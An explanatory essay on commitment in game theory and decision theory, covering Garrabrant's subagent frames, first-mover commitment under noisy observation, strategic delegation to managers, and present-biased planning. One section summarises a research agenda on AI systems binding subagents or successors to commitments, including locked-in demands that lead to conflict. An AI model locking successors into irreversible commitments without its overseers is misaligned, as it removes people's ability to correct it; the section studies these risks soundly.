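Garrabrant and colleagues give a short proof. If C₀ ◁ C₁, the currying definition supplies a table M whose cells are options of C₁. Deleting from C₁ the rows for any options that never appear in M gives C₂, which is an additive subagent of C₁ because it has the same columns and a subset of its rows. Every option of C₂ appears somewhere in M, so C₀ is a multiplicative subagent of C₂. Conversely, additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the subagent relation is transitive, so if C₀ is a multiplicative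 subagent of an additive subagent of C₁, it is also a subagent of C₁.

Garrabrant illustrates the theorem with a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, they give up every option in which they play baseball, and each child is then a member of the football team. A child playing football has different options and different things to respond to than the same child playing baseball, so the two need separate frames. Garrabrant concedes that the split may feel less natural in other cases.

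The two steps, commitment and membership, seem natural enough for Ulysses. The rows of the frame are his possible plans for the whole voyage. In the commitment step, the ropes delete the plans in which he leaves the mast during the song. In the membership step, the man who hears the Sirens counts as a team member because he is a later stage of the agent that remains.

### One concept or two?

Garrabrant's case for treating commitment and membership as one concept rests mainly on a third definition, which is equivalent to the other two and shorter than either. It uses a frame called ⊥, whose agent picks the outcome from all the possible worlds. C is a subagent of D if every morphism from C to ⊥ can be written as a morphism from C to D followed by one from D to ⊥. Each morphism from C to ⊥ corresponds to one column of C, because fixing the column gives every option a definite outcome. This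 definition therefore restates the covering definition without mentioning rows or columns.

That definition covers both deleting options and having teammates, though it mentions neither. By the decomposition theorem, it covers only these two and their combinations. It would be surprising for so brief a condition to capture both commitment and membership so exactly if they had little in common.

But the theorem can also support the opposite view. Garrabrant and colleagues recommend using it to clarify a subagent relation by restating that relation in terms of the more familiar additive and multiplicative ones. If those two are easier to understand, and every other case is built from them, perhaps they are the basic concepts and "subagent" is just a name for what they produce together.

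Singling out a player from a team only moves the line between agent and environment, and the same outcomes are still possible. A commitment doesn't move that line, but it can permanently remove outcomes from the table. For example, after the driver gives up the country road, no cell in her table contains a 6.

The number of rows also means different things in the two cases. Garrabrant gives the example of Yosef and Zoe, who write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. At the start Yosef has eight distinct plans, because he has two choices for the first digit and four ways to make the third depend on Zoe's. Once he has chosen the first digit, it becomes part of the later Yosef's environment. The later Yosef has sixteen plans, one for each way the third digit could depend on the first two. He has twice as many rows, although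 he no longer controls the first digit. A commitment could also have taken the first digit out of his control, but it would have deleted rows to do so.

The general definition also allows members of a team to have no influence, or to want different things from the other members. Garrabrant describes a frame with one row as a powerless bystander. Someone who only watches to see whether cake or pie arrives has such a frame, with one column for each dessert. Both of the team's options appear in it, so the bystander counts as a multiplicative subagent of the team. Similarly, if we treat two chess opponents as a single agent that settles how the game goes, each player is a multiplicative subagent of the pair.

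The word "subagent" is therefore misleading if it suggests a weaker agent. One reader of Garrabrant's theory wished that the triangle had a line under it, like the sign for "less than or equal to", since every agent is a subagent of itself. That would help, but the comparison with numbers would still be imperfect, because two numbers that are each less than or equal to the other must be the same, whereas Alice and the team are subagents of each other and still differ. Except in degenerate frames without any columns, a subagent can't ensure anything that the larger agent can't.

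Another reader, who works with category theory, compared Garrabrant's relation with the standard notion of a subobject. For frames, C is a subobject of D if there is a single morphism from C to D in which g never sends two options to the same one and h reaches every column of C. C's agent then has a subset of the larger agent's options and may be unable to tell some of the environment's states apart. The reader noted that precommitment looks like a special case in which the columns stay the same. Every subobject is a subagent, but the reverse isn't true.

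The stricter notion removes the loop in the dessert example. The team is a subobject of Alice, because its two options match her first two rows and both of her columns can map to its single column. Alice isn't a subobject of the team, because the team's single column can't map to both of hers. Any two finite frames that are subobjects of each other are the same apart from their labels.

The reader accepted that Garrabrant had chosen the looser relation to express what he wanted. The stricter one would leave out most football players and most later selves, but it would still include everyone who has deleted some of their own options. A theorist needs only the stricter relation to describe what the ropes do to Ulysses. The looser one becomes useful when the theorist also wants to treat Ulysses at the mast as a separate agent from the Ulysses who gave the orders. The reason for separating them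 is then that time has passed, not that he is tied up.

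## Why fewer options can be worth more when others respond

If a commitment only deletes rows from an agent's table, it is hard to see why anyone would make one. Suppose an agent has a set A of options, gives each state e of the environment a probability p(e), and gets utility u from each outcome. The most it can expect is

V(A) = max over a in A of Σₑ p(e) · u(a · e)

If the agent keeps only a subset B of the options in A, the best option in B was already available in A, so V(B) can't be higher than V(A). At best the agent loses nothing, like the driver who gave up a highway she would never have taken.

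Anyone who thinks that commitment can benefit an agent must therefore reject a premise. The formula uses the same probabilities for both sets, which is wrong if someone learns of the commitment and reacts to it. It also uses the same utility to rate the options now and to choose among them later, which is wrong for Ulysses and anyone else whose later self has different preferences. Schelling's house buyer illustrates the first problem alone, because only the seller's behavior changes.

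### A game with a reacting rival

Suppose two people own firms that make the same product. The first mover can make a normal amount (Up) or a large amount (Down). Her rival can make a normal amount (Left) or cut back (Right). In each cell, the first number is her payoff and the second is his.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If they choose at the same time, she plays Up, because it earns her one more than Down whatever he does. He can work this out, so he plays Left and she gets 2. Up and Left form the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

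Now suppose she commits to Down and he sees it. His best reply is Right, so she gets 3. He is no worse off, since he gets 1 whether or not she commits.

She can do better still by committing to toss a fair coin between Up and Down. Left and Right are then equally good for him, and if he breaks the tie in her favour by playing Right, she averages 3.5. If she doesn't trust him to do so, she can commit to playing Up 49% of the time. He then strictly prefers Right, and she averages 3.49. He must know that she is using the coin but not see how it lands. If he saw the result, he would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and she would average only 2.5. Tossing the coin raises her average but lowers his to 0.5.

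Deleting Up lowers her best payoff in every column of the table, from 2 to 1 against Left and from 4 to 3 against Right. Committing gets her 3 instead of 2 only because he plays Right when she commits and Left when she doesn't, and the table doesn't show how her commitment changes his choice.

### Making commitment one of the options

A larger frame can show this. Its rows include committing, and each column is a policy for what the rival does if he sees her commit to Down and what he does if he doesn't. The entries are her payoffs.

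| | Left regardless | Right only if she commits | Left only if she commits | Right regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't commit, play Up | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Don't commit, play Down | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Commit to Down | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Committing to Down is her best row in only one column, where he plays Right if she commits and Left if she doesn't. But she should expect that policy from a rival who cares about his own payoff, because Right is his best reply to Down and Left is his best reply to Up, which she would play if she didn't commit.

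The argument that deletion never helps still holds in this frame. The rival's policy is the same whichever row she picks, so the probabilities of the columns don't have to change when she commits. Deleting the bottom row would lower her payoff by 1 if he has the policy she expects. So she values an extra option, the power to make a commitment that he can see. Using that power leaves her with fewer options than before, but it doesn't make her better off than someone who could choose freely from all three rows.

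If we dropped the two middle columns, as in Garrabrant's umbrella example, only the columns in which the rival ignores her would remain, and committing would never leave her better off.

Whether she should commit also depends on how likely she thinks he is to react. Suppose she believes with probability q that he will play Right if she commits and Left if she doesn't, and otherwise expects him to play Left either way. Her expected payoff is 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, if she commits and 2 if she doesn't, so she should commit only if q is more than one half.

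### What a first mover can count on

The advantage extends beyond these payoffs. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, compared a game in which two players choose simultaneously with a version in which one commits to a strategy and the other always chooses a best reply. They proved that, as a set, the committing player's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as her Nash equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game. The result also covers correlated equilibria, in which players can coordinate by following recommendations based on a shared random signal.

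A rival with several best replies might choose any of them, so the first mover's possible payoffs form an interval, as Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) explain in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*. The lower end is at least as high as her worst Nash payoff, and the upper end is at least as high as her best one. In games without troublesome ties, the interval shrinks to one number, which is at least as high as every Nash payoff she could get.

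The reason in those games is that the first mover can always commit to her strategy from any Nash equilibrium. One of the rival's best replies then gives her at least her Nash payoff. If he is indifferent between that reply and others, she can shift her probabilities slightly so that he strictly prefers it, as with the 49% coin.

The theorem depends on her ability to commit to a mixed strategy. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who had to commit to either heads or tails would lose every time to an opponent who saw the commitment. If she commits to a fair toss instead, she does as well as she would in simultaneous play. Leonardos and Melolidakis also prove that, when there are no troublesome ties, a first mover whose best commitment is to a single option gets no more than she could get in some Nash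 equilibrium. So if she can beat every equilibrium, her best commitment must be mixed. In the game above, committing to Down already beats the only Nash equilibrium, but committing to the coin toss is better still.

The theorem also requires exactly two players. Von Stengel and Zamir found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more. One difficulty is that two followers must respond to each other as well as to the first mover, so her commitment doesn't settle what either should do.

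One player also has to go first, and both may want to. Leonardos and Melolidakis think nobody has settled how to choose who does.

Extra options can hurt a first mover only when she cannot commit. They never lower her payoff from the best available commitment, but they may raise or lower her Nash payoff. If the owner in the example loses Up, her Nash payoff rises from 2 to 3, but her best payoff from commitment falls from 3.5 to 3.

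Having more options can leave a player much worse off, as in the Traveler's Dilemma. In the usual version, two travellers each claim a whole number of dollars from $2 to $100 for identical lost luggage. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the traveller who claimed less gets $2 extra and the other gets $2 less. If one traveller can only claim $100 and the other knows this, the other does best to claim $99, so the first receives $97. If both can make any claim, each has a reason to undercut the other, and the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. The first traveller then receives $2, which is $95 less than when she could only claim $100.

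### If the rival might misread the commitment

Schelling gave two conditions for a commitment to bring a strategic advantage: it has to be irreversible, and the rival has to learn of it reliably. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the rival's observation of the commitment eliminates the first mover's advantage.

Suppose the owner chooses Up or Down before her rival does, and he sees a report of her choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If he is certain that she will play Down, he must treat any report of Up as an error, so he plays Right whatever the report. But then she would get 4 by switching to Up, so his certainty was misplaced. If he is certain that she will play Up, he plays Left whatever the report, and she has no reason to switch. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is therefore Up and Left, the same as in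 simultaneous play, even though the report is 99% accurate.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ignoring mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the game Bagwell analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full commitment outcome.

Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, worked out all the equilibria of the game above, but with each of the first mover's payoffs lowered by 1. The equilibria described here assume that the error rate, ε, is below one quarter. In the one that van Damme and Hurkens favour, she plays Down with probability 1 − ε. He always plays Right when the report is Down, and plays Right with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) when it is Up, which is about 49% if ε is 1%. He is willing to randomise because a report of Up is equally likely to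 be a true report of her rare Up or a false report of her usual Down. With the payoffs in the table above, she averages about 2.99, compared with 3 if he could see perfectly. In a third equilibrium, she almost always plays Up and averages about 2.01.

The disagreement is about which equilibrium people would reach. Under Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection, they reach the one near full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag modelled populations of players who learn or imitate over time, and mostly got the opposite result. In a broad class of models with finite populations and rare random changes of strategy, play ends up at Up and Left if the population is larger than 1/ε, which is 100 for a 1% error rate. Only one of the processes they studied uniquely selects the commitment outcome, and they consider it somewhat unrealistic for players to have the information that process requires.

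Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tried a similar game with economics students in Berlin. They ran three versions with 40 students each, in which the report to the second player was always correct, wrong 1% of the time, or wrong 10% of the time. The students kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 first movers made the commitment in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. With perfect observation, it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller put down mainly to boredom.

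Bagwell's equilibrium predicts that first movers will give up on commitment as they gain experience, but they committed more. However, five rounds are not the long run that Oechssler and Schlag modelled, and the first-round figures for 10% noise suggest that obvious unreliability discourages people at first.

Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Adolph showing that mistakes by the first mover can also rescue the commitment. If the owner intends to play Down but plays Up by mistake more often than the report is wrong, a report of Up is more likely to be true than false. The rival would ignore the report if she never made mistakes, but now he has a reason to believe it and play Left, which gives her a reason to stick to Down.

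*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) studies games with several leaders and followers, where the results are less clear-cut. Unless payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one outcome that rational players could reach with perfect observation has a close counterpart when observation is slightly noisy.

A related problem arises if the report is accurate but the rival has to pay to read it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including competition between firms over quantities, even a small cost of observing the first mover's action leaves equilibrium payoffs the same as if the action were invisible. If the rival is sure that the first mover has played Down, he won't pay to check, and if he won't check, she would rather play Up. In the same analysis, commitment regains its value if the players are not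 fully rational.

The two-by-two game also has an equilibrium in which both players randomise and commitment keeps its full value. Suppose looking lowers his payoff by 0.01. She plays Down 99% of the time, and he looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking. He gets 0.99 whether or not he looks. She gets 3 from Down and also averages 3 from Up, because half the time he sees that she played Up and plays Left. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) reports a consistent result for a contest in which the second player buys a more or less precise signal. That game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

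In all these models, the rival responds to evidence of what the first mover has done. A rival who could predict the first mover's choice from her character would not need that evidence, and she might not need to commit herself.

### Making the commitment hard to undo

Once the rival has played Right, the owner would like to switch to Up and get 4 instead of 3. If she can still switch when he can no longer respond, he should expect her to do so and disregard her announcement that she will play Down.

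A penalty can stop her from playing Up only if it is large enough, because Up is worth 1 more to her than Down in both columns. If she has to forfeit 1.5 for playing Up, its payoffs fall to 0.5 and 2.5, so Down becomes better in both columns. The rival sees this and plays Right, and she gets 3 and forfeits nothing. If the forfeit is only 0.5, Up is still better for her. The rival plays Left, she plays Up, and she gets 1.5 after the forfeit, which is worse than if she had never agreed to it. The rival's choice therefore depends on the size of the penalty, which did not matter in Rachel's frame.

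The forfeit also works only if the rival expects it to stay in force. Suppose it would go to a third party, who gets nothing as long as she plays Down. After the rival has played Right, she could offer the third party 0.5 to release her. She would then play Up and keep 3.5, and the third party would have 0.5 instead of nothing. Both gain, so a rival who thinks she and the third party can make this deal in time should play Left. In Schelling's house sale, the opponent might buy off the third party, whereas here the person who made the commitment might do so.

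A bond that nobody can cancel is risky for the player who makes it. If her rival fails to notice the commitment, or notices it and plays Left anyway, she is stuck with a payoff of 1 when she could have had 2.

### Hiring someone who wants something else

The owner can also hand the decision to a representative who prefers Down. She doesn't need to forbid Up, because he would not choose it. Paying him according to what he does can be enough, and the rival then faces someone with different incentives. In Garrabrant's terms, the owner and her representative form a team, since her choice of whom to hire and his choice of what to do jointly determine what the firm does. He is therefore a multiplicative subagent of the team, but the frame leaves out his preference for Down, which is why she hired him.

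In a 1987 model by the economists Fershtman and Judd, the owners of competing firms care about profit, but each can pay a manager partly according to revenue. A manager rewarded for revenue gives less weight to costs and so produces more. Rival firms see the contract and reduce their own output.

Suppose two firms each have a cost of 8 per unit, and the price is 20 minus their total output. If both owners run their own firms, each produces 4 units and earns a profit of 16. The first owner would do better if she produced 6 and her rival produced 3, but she couldn't be trusted to produce 6 herself, because once he had settled on 3 she would want to produce only 4.5. So she hires a manager whose pay depends five-eighths on profit and three-eighths on revenue. The manager acts as though each unit cost 5, which makes 6 units the manager's best output when the rival produces 3.

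| | Outputs | Profits before paying managers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner hires a manager | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Only the first owner hires one | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners hire managers | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

In the last row, each owner chooses the pay scheme that is best given the other's, which puts a weight of three-tenths on revenue. Yet both owners earn less than they would if neither could delegate. Von Stengel and Zamir's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers the case where one player commits and the other remains free to respond.

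There is some evidence that companies do this. US companies had to start disclosing executive pay in detail in 2006 or 2007, depending on when their financial year ended. Bloomfield (2018), in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay*, looked at industries where firms tend to cut back when a competitor expands. About 10% of these firms adopted revenue-based pay for the first time in their first year under the rule. The figure was more than 15% for firms with above-median market shares, which have more influence over their competitors, and less than 7% for the others. Nothing similar happened in industries where firms respond aggressively to aggressive competitors. After the rule, but not before it, firms also tended to have lower production costs when their competitors relied more on revenue-based pay.

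Companies have other reasons for paying managers based on revenue, such as shielding them from costs they can't control. But the disclosure rule shouldn't have strengthened those reasons, least of all for large firms in particular industries. The weakest point is probably how the study classifies industries by the way firms respond to each other. This is notoriously difficult, so Bloomfield used three different measures to guard against mistakes.

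The timing of the change fits a theoretical result in *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) about whether a contract can work as a precommitment if outsiders can't see it. Suppose the owner in the two-by-two game says she has hired someone who prefers Down. If her rival believed this and played Right, she would secretly hire someone who prefers Up. He therefore plays Left, just as he would if she had no representative. Even if he guesses the contract correctly, it can't influence him, because he wouldn't notice if she changed it.

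Katz proved that hidden contracts leave the Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if the owner and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. For example, a firm might need to give its manager certain incentives just to get him to work hard. Rivals can then infer something about his incentives without reading his contract, so a clause that has nothing to do with them may still commit him.

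Others may be able to see that a player has hired a delegate even if the contract is secret. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives the example of an ultimatum game. The proposer can make a low offer, which would leave $5 for himself and $1 for the responder, or a high offer, which would leave $1 for himself and $5 for the responder. A responder who plays for herself accepts $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer. Suppose she can instead hire a delegate on one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either. The proposer can see that he is facing a delegate, but not which contract the delegate has.

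A low offer gets the proposer $5 if the delegate is weak and nothing if the delegate is tough, while a high offer gets him $1 either way. He should make the high offer if he thinks the chance of a tough delegate is at least four in five. Koçkesen and Ok argue that he should expect a tough delegate, because a responder wouldn't pay someone to accept an offer she would have accepted herself for free. The responder comes out ahead if the total cost of hiring is less than $4.

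This reasoning assumes that the proposer sees the hiring as deliberate. In another equilibrium, the responder doesn't hire a delegate because the proposer would assume the hiring was a mistake and offer $1 anyway. Koçkesen and Ok find that equilibrium less plausible, since hiring someone takes time and effort. They also assume that the responder can't renegotiate the contract once the game has started. If she could, then once a low offer arrived, she would want the delegate to accept $1 rather than get nothing.

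Delegation can also benefit both sides. Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, studies games where players move in turn and both sides sign hidden contracts with delegates. Such contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game in which both players get more than they could guarantee themselves. Some of those outcomes are better for both players than what they would reach without delegates.

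### Binding AI subagents

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, considers a similar arrangement in a 2026 research agenda. An AI system might commit itself by deploying subagents, here meaning separate agents, and binding them to instructions that others can audit. Auditing would address the problem of secret contracts, and binding would address second thoughts. Such systems could also make commitments that depend on each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An AI could commit to cooperate if and only if the other had committed to the same strategy. But the agenda also describes how two systems could commit themselves to a conflict. Each locks a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, and because verifying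 the other's commitment takes time, each finds out too late that the demands add up to 120%. A similar clash can occur in the two-by-two game. If the owner locks in Down while her rival locks in Left, she gets 1 and he gets nothing, the worst result for both.

As a remedy, the Center proposes a class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents bargain so that all of them end up better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two systems could keep their original demands but agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another method is to give a successor a surrogate goal that it cares about slightly more than its original goal, so that anyone making threats will aim them at the surrogate. The successor would concede no more than before, and carrying out a threat would do less harm to what the successor's creator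 valued. A hasty commitment could rule out such an agreement later, and the Center thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

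## Present and future selves with different preferences

Ulysses needs the ropes because the Sirens' song changes what he wants, not because he is trying to influence a rival. Strotz showed that the passage of time can also change what an ordinary consumer wants, even if the consumer knows exactly what will happen.

### Why today's best plan doesn't last

Strotz imagines a consumer with a fixed stock to use up between date 0 and date T. At date τ, she rates a consumption plan C by

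Φ(τ) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

Here u is the utility of consuming C(t) at date t, and λ is the weight she gives that utility. The weight depends on how far away the date is and equals 1 for the present.

A person can also care more about one date than another for reasons unrelated to how far away the dates are. Strotz uses the example of drinking champagne on his birthday, 26 September. The fact that it is his birthday doesn't become more important as the day approaches, so it belongs in u. If he cares less about the champagne because September is far off, that belongs in the weight λ, which rises as September gets nearer.

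The consumer's best plan gives every date the same discounted marginal utility. Otherwise, she could do better by moving a little consumption from one date to another. But at a later date, she will discount the remaining dates by how far away they are then. If that changes their relative weights, her old plan will no longer equalize discounted marginal utility, and she will want to revise it even though she has learned nothing new.

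The plan survives only if the relative weights never change. If two dates are d apart and the nearer one is x away, the further one has a relative weight of λ(x + d)/λ(x). This has to be the same for every x, including x = 0, where it equals λ(d). So λ(x + d) must equal λ(x) · λ(d), and the only continuous functions that satisfy this are λ(t) = kᵗ. This is exponential discounting, which takes the same percentage off for each extra unit of delay. Strotz calls it the "harmony case", in which a person who decides in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 will still agree with the decision in 1957.

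The result requires the weights to depend only on distance in time. *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (Tyson 2007) gives the more general condition that the weight of date s, viewed from date t, can be written as σ(s)/σ(t) for some function σ. A person who always counts the year 1960 double satisfies this condition and never changes her plans, even though her discounting isn't exponential.

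Strotz guessed that most people are born with a discount function that falls steeply at first and then levels off. This would explain why resolutions so often begin next month, and why the US Army offered volunteers a furlough that started on the day they enlisted. Volunteers could have put their affairs in order before enlisting, so he thought the furlough attracted people who wanted the security of army life, but not right away.

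### Six soon or ten later

Economists often use a simpler discount function with the same general shape, known as β–δ discounting. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, trace it to a 1968 paper by Phelps and Pollak. At time t, the agent maximises

U(t) = u(c(t)) + β · [δ · u(c(t+1)) + δ² · u(c(t+2)) + …]

The factor δ represents ordinary exponential discounting. A factor β below 1 reduces the weight of everything in the future, which gives the agent a present bias.

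Suppose β is 1/2 and δ is 1, so there is no other discounting. The agent can have a reward worth 6 at time 1 or one worth 10 at time 2.

| | 6 at time 1 | 10 at time 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the time-0 self | 3 | 5 |
| Value to the time-1 self | 6 | 5 |

At time 0 both rewards are in the future, so she halves both and prefers to wait. At time 1 she halves only the later one, so she takes the 6.

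A sophisticated agent predicts that without a commitment she will take the early reward, which is worth 3 to her at time 0. With a commitment she gets the later reward, which is worth 5. She would therefore sacrifice up to 2 units of time-0 utility to delete the early reward. A naive agent expects to wait, so she sees no reason to sacrifice anything. If neither commits, both behave identically at time 1 and take the early reward of 6.

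Impatience alone would not produce this demand for commitment. An agent who discounts exponentially, halving a reward's value for each period of delay, values the earlier and later rewards at 3 and 2.5 at time 0, and at 6 and 5 at time 1. At time 0 she puts less weight on time 2 than the present-biased agent does, but she prefers the earlier reward at both times, so she has no reason to bind herself.

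A penalty would work too. If she has to pay as soon as she takes the early reward, any penalty above 1 will make her wait. If the payment isn't due until time 2, the penalty has to be above 2, because her time-1 self will discount it by half.

People may also foresee their present bias but underestimate it. Tyson notes that O'Donoghue and Rabin call this partial naivete. Suppose she thinks that her β at time 1 will be 0.58. She then expects to value the later reward at 5.8, so she concludes that an immediate penalty of 0.3, which reduces the early reward from 6 to 5.7, will be enough to make her wait. But when the time comes she values the later reward at only 5, so she takes the early reward and ends up with 5.7 after the penalty. If she had been completely naive, or had expected any β above 0.6, she would have predicted that she would wait, set no penalty and ended up with the whole 6.

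Tyson complains that economists assume, largely out of habit, that real people are mostly sophisticated. The economist David Laibson had cited people's large holdings of assets that are hard to sell, such as houses and pensions, as a sign that they want to restrict their future choices. But people buy houses for many reasons, and Tyson suggests that employers and governments may have designed retirement plans to steer people who would not have thought of restraining themselves. Holding a pension is also weak evidence of sophistication if the holder got a tax break for it.

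### Why people so rarely bind themselves

Strotz's first remedy for such a conflict is precommitment. He sees it in a worker who always takes on a new debt after paying off an old one. Actors who hire a firm to manage their money may be precommitting too, although he grants that such firms have other and perhaps more important functions.

He attributes the rarity of precommitment mainly to uncertainty, and the example above shows how much difference uncertainty can make. Suppose that, with probability q, an emergency will make the early reward worth 20 rather than 6. The time-0 self can expect 3(1 − q) + 10q, or 3 + 7q, without a commitment and gets 5 with one. If q is more than 2/7, or about 29%, she should turn down the commitment even if it is free and she is sure that she will otherwise take the early reward.

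Strotz also thought that upbringing hides much of the problem. Parents teach children to be thrifty, which in his terms means acting as if they discounted at a constant rate. This changes some people's tastes, so they never want to precommit. Others only learn to behave consistently, and they still have occasional "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

### Planning around a later self

The second remedy, consistent planning, is for people who can't bind themselves. Strotz describes it as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". He compares the successive selves to a family of brothers who share the income from an estate. Each year the eldest brother decides how to divide it, then dies, and the next one takes over. A brother who dislikes how his successor will divide the money can set up an irrevocable trust, which is precommitment, or be extra generous to his own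 favourites while he is still in charge. These are not brothers in Garrabrant's sense, since they all exist and take turns.

Suppose a consumer has 12 units to use at times 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 as before, and her utility at each time is the logarithm of what she consumes. At time 0 she wants to consume 6 units now and 3 at each later time. But at time 1 she will regard that moment as the present and give it twice the weight of time 2, so she will consume two thirds of whatever she has left.

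To plan consistently, she starts with this prediction and works backwards. If she leaves R units for later, she will consume 2R/3 at time 1 and R/3 at time 2. Her best choice at time 0 is R = 6, so she consumes 6, then 4, then 2.

A naive consumer does the same. She also starts with 6, planning to consume 3 in each of the two later periods, but at time 1 she changes her mind and takes 4. The two choose the same amount at time 0 because, with logarithmic utility, a bad division of the remainder lowers utility by the same amount whatever the size of the remainder. Foreseeing the bad division therefore gives the sophisticated consumer no reason to leave more or less. With most other utility functions, the two would consume different amounts at time 0. Even with logarithmic utility, the sophisticated consumer would give up about 0.35 of her 12 units to guarantee an even split of the remainder,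 while the naive one would give up nothing.

Strotz got the consistent plan wrong. He let each self rearrange consumption only within a very short interval, keeping the total for that interval fixed. Under this restriction, only the rate at which the discount function λ falls at the present moment matters. He concluded that a consistent planner should discount the whole future exponentially at that initial rate, which is the highest of a present-biased person's discount rates.

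The economist Robert Pollak corrected Strotz in 1968. Encarnacion summarises the argument in *A Simple Solution to the Strotz Consistency Problem*. Pollak divided the period at a finite number of decision points, found the best plan from the last point onwards, and worked back to the start, requiring each self to accept what the later selves would choose. He then let the number of decision points grow without limit. With logarithmic utility, this produced the path that a naive consumer would follow, which differed from the path given by Strotz's formula.

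The same thing happens with the 12 units. The nearest equivalent of Strotz's formula is to discount by one half at every step.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan, as seen from time 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Pollak's method | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Strotz's formula | 6.86 | 3.43 | 1.71 |
| Encarnacion's proposal | 6 | 3.71 | 2.29 |

The time-0 self prefers the plan in the second row to the plan in the third, and the time-1 self would carry out the second-row plan. So Strotz's formula doesn't give the best plan she will follow. Its plan has her spend too much at the start.

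Encarnacion accepts that Strotz chose the wrong rate but wants to keep exponential discounting. He proposes that the planner pick the constant rate that gives the present its original share of the total weight. But under such a plan, the time-1 self has 6 units left and would rather take 4 than the planned 3.71. She will stick to 3.71 only if she has adopted the new discount rate, in which case there was no conflict to solve. Encarnacion also objects that Pollak's method involves a kind of precommitment, because it limits the later selves' choices. This seems mistaken, since the method works backwards only to predict those choices.

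Strotz had nearly reached Pollak's approach himself. In a footnote, he mentioned a version in which the person chooses one period's consumption at a time. He thought it looked more complex and less fruitful, and said his work on it was not yet complete.

### Each date as a player

In 1973, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated a person's selves at different dates as separate players in a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium among them. The earliest self moves first, and each self wants whatever is best by its own preferences.

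This makes precommitment much less puzzling. When the time-0 self deletes the reward of 6, she takes an option away from the time-1 self rather than giving up one of her own. The time-1 self is worse off by her own standards, because she gets something worth 5 to her instead of 6. Seip's remark that people in politics only try to bind others would then apply to private life too. In Garrabrant's terms, the time-1 self without the early reward is an additive subagent of the time-1 self who still has it. The selves at different times are more like members of a team, since each makes one of the choices that together determine what the person does.

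The game may not have a solution, though. Gul and Pesendorfer give an example, based on Peleg and Yaari's, with four periods, utility equal to consumption, β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

- In period 1, the agent picks a number g between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − g.
- In period 2, she can consume 1 and face a temptation in period 3, or consume only 0.4 and be sure of getting 1 in each of the last two periods.
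- If she faces the temptation in period 3, she can have g immediately and nothing in period 4, or nothing immediately and 1 in period 4.

The period-3 self values the delayed 1 at 0.5, so she gives in to the temptation if g is above 0.5. The period-2 self foresees this. If g is 0.5 or less, she expects the period-3 self to wait, so consuming 1 is worth 1.5 to her, compared with 1.4 for the safe course. If g is above 0.5, consuming 1 is worth at most 1.4, so she takes the safe course. The period-1 self wants her to take the safe course because it gives a total of 2.4 in the later periods rather than 2. So the period-1 self wants the temptation to be just strong enough to make the period-2 self distrust the period-3 self.

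| g | Value to the period-1 self |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.501 | 1.699 |
| 0.51 | 1.69 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 |

The value rises as g falls toward 0.5, but drops to 1.5 when g is exactly 0.5. She therefore has no best choice, because for any number above 0.5 that she picks, a slightly smaller one still above 0.5 would have been better.

At exactly 0.5, the period-3 self is indifferent between taking it and waiting. Consistent planning breaks such ties in favour of the previous self, who here wants her to wait. If she took the 0.5 instead, the period-1 self would have a best choice. But Gul and Pesendorfer say that any tie-breaking rule that depends only on past consumption leads to similar problems. Peleg and Yaari solved this by letting each self's behaviour also depend on the options earlier selves had faced. That guarantees an equilibrium, but a tiny change in the options can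 then make behaviour jump.

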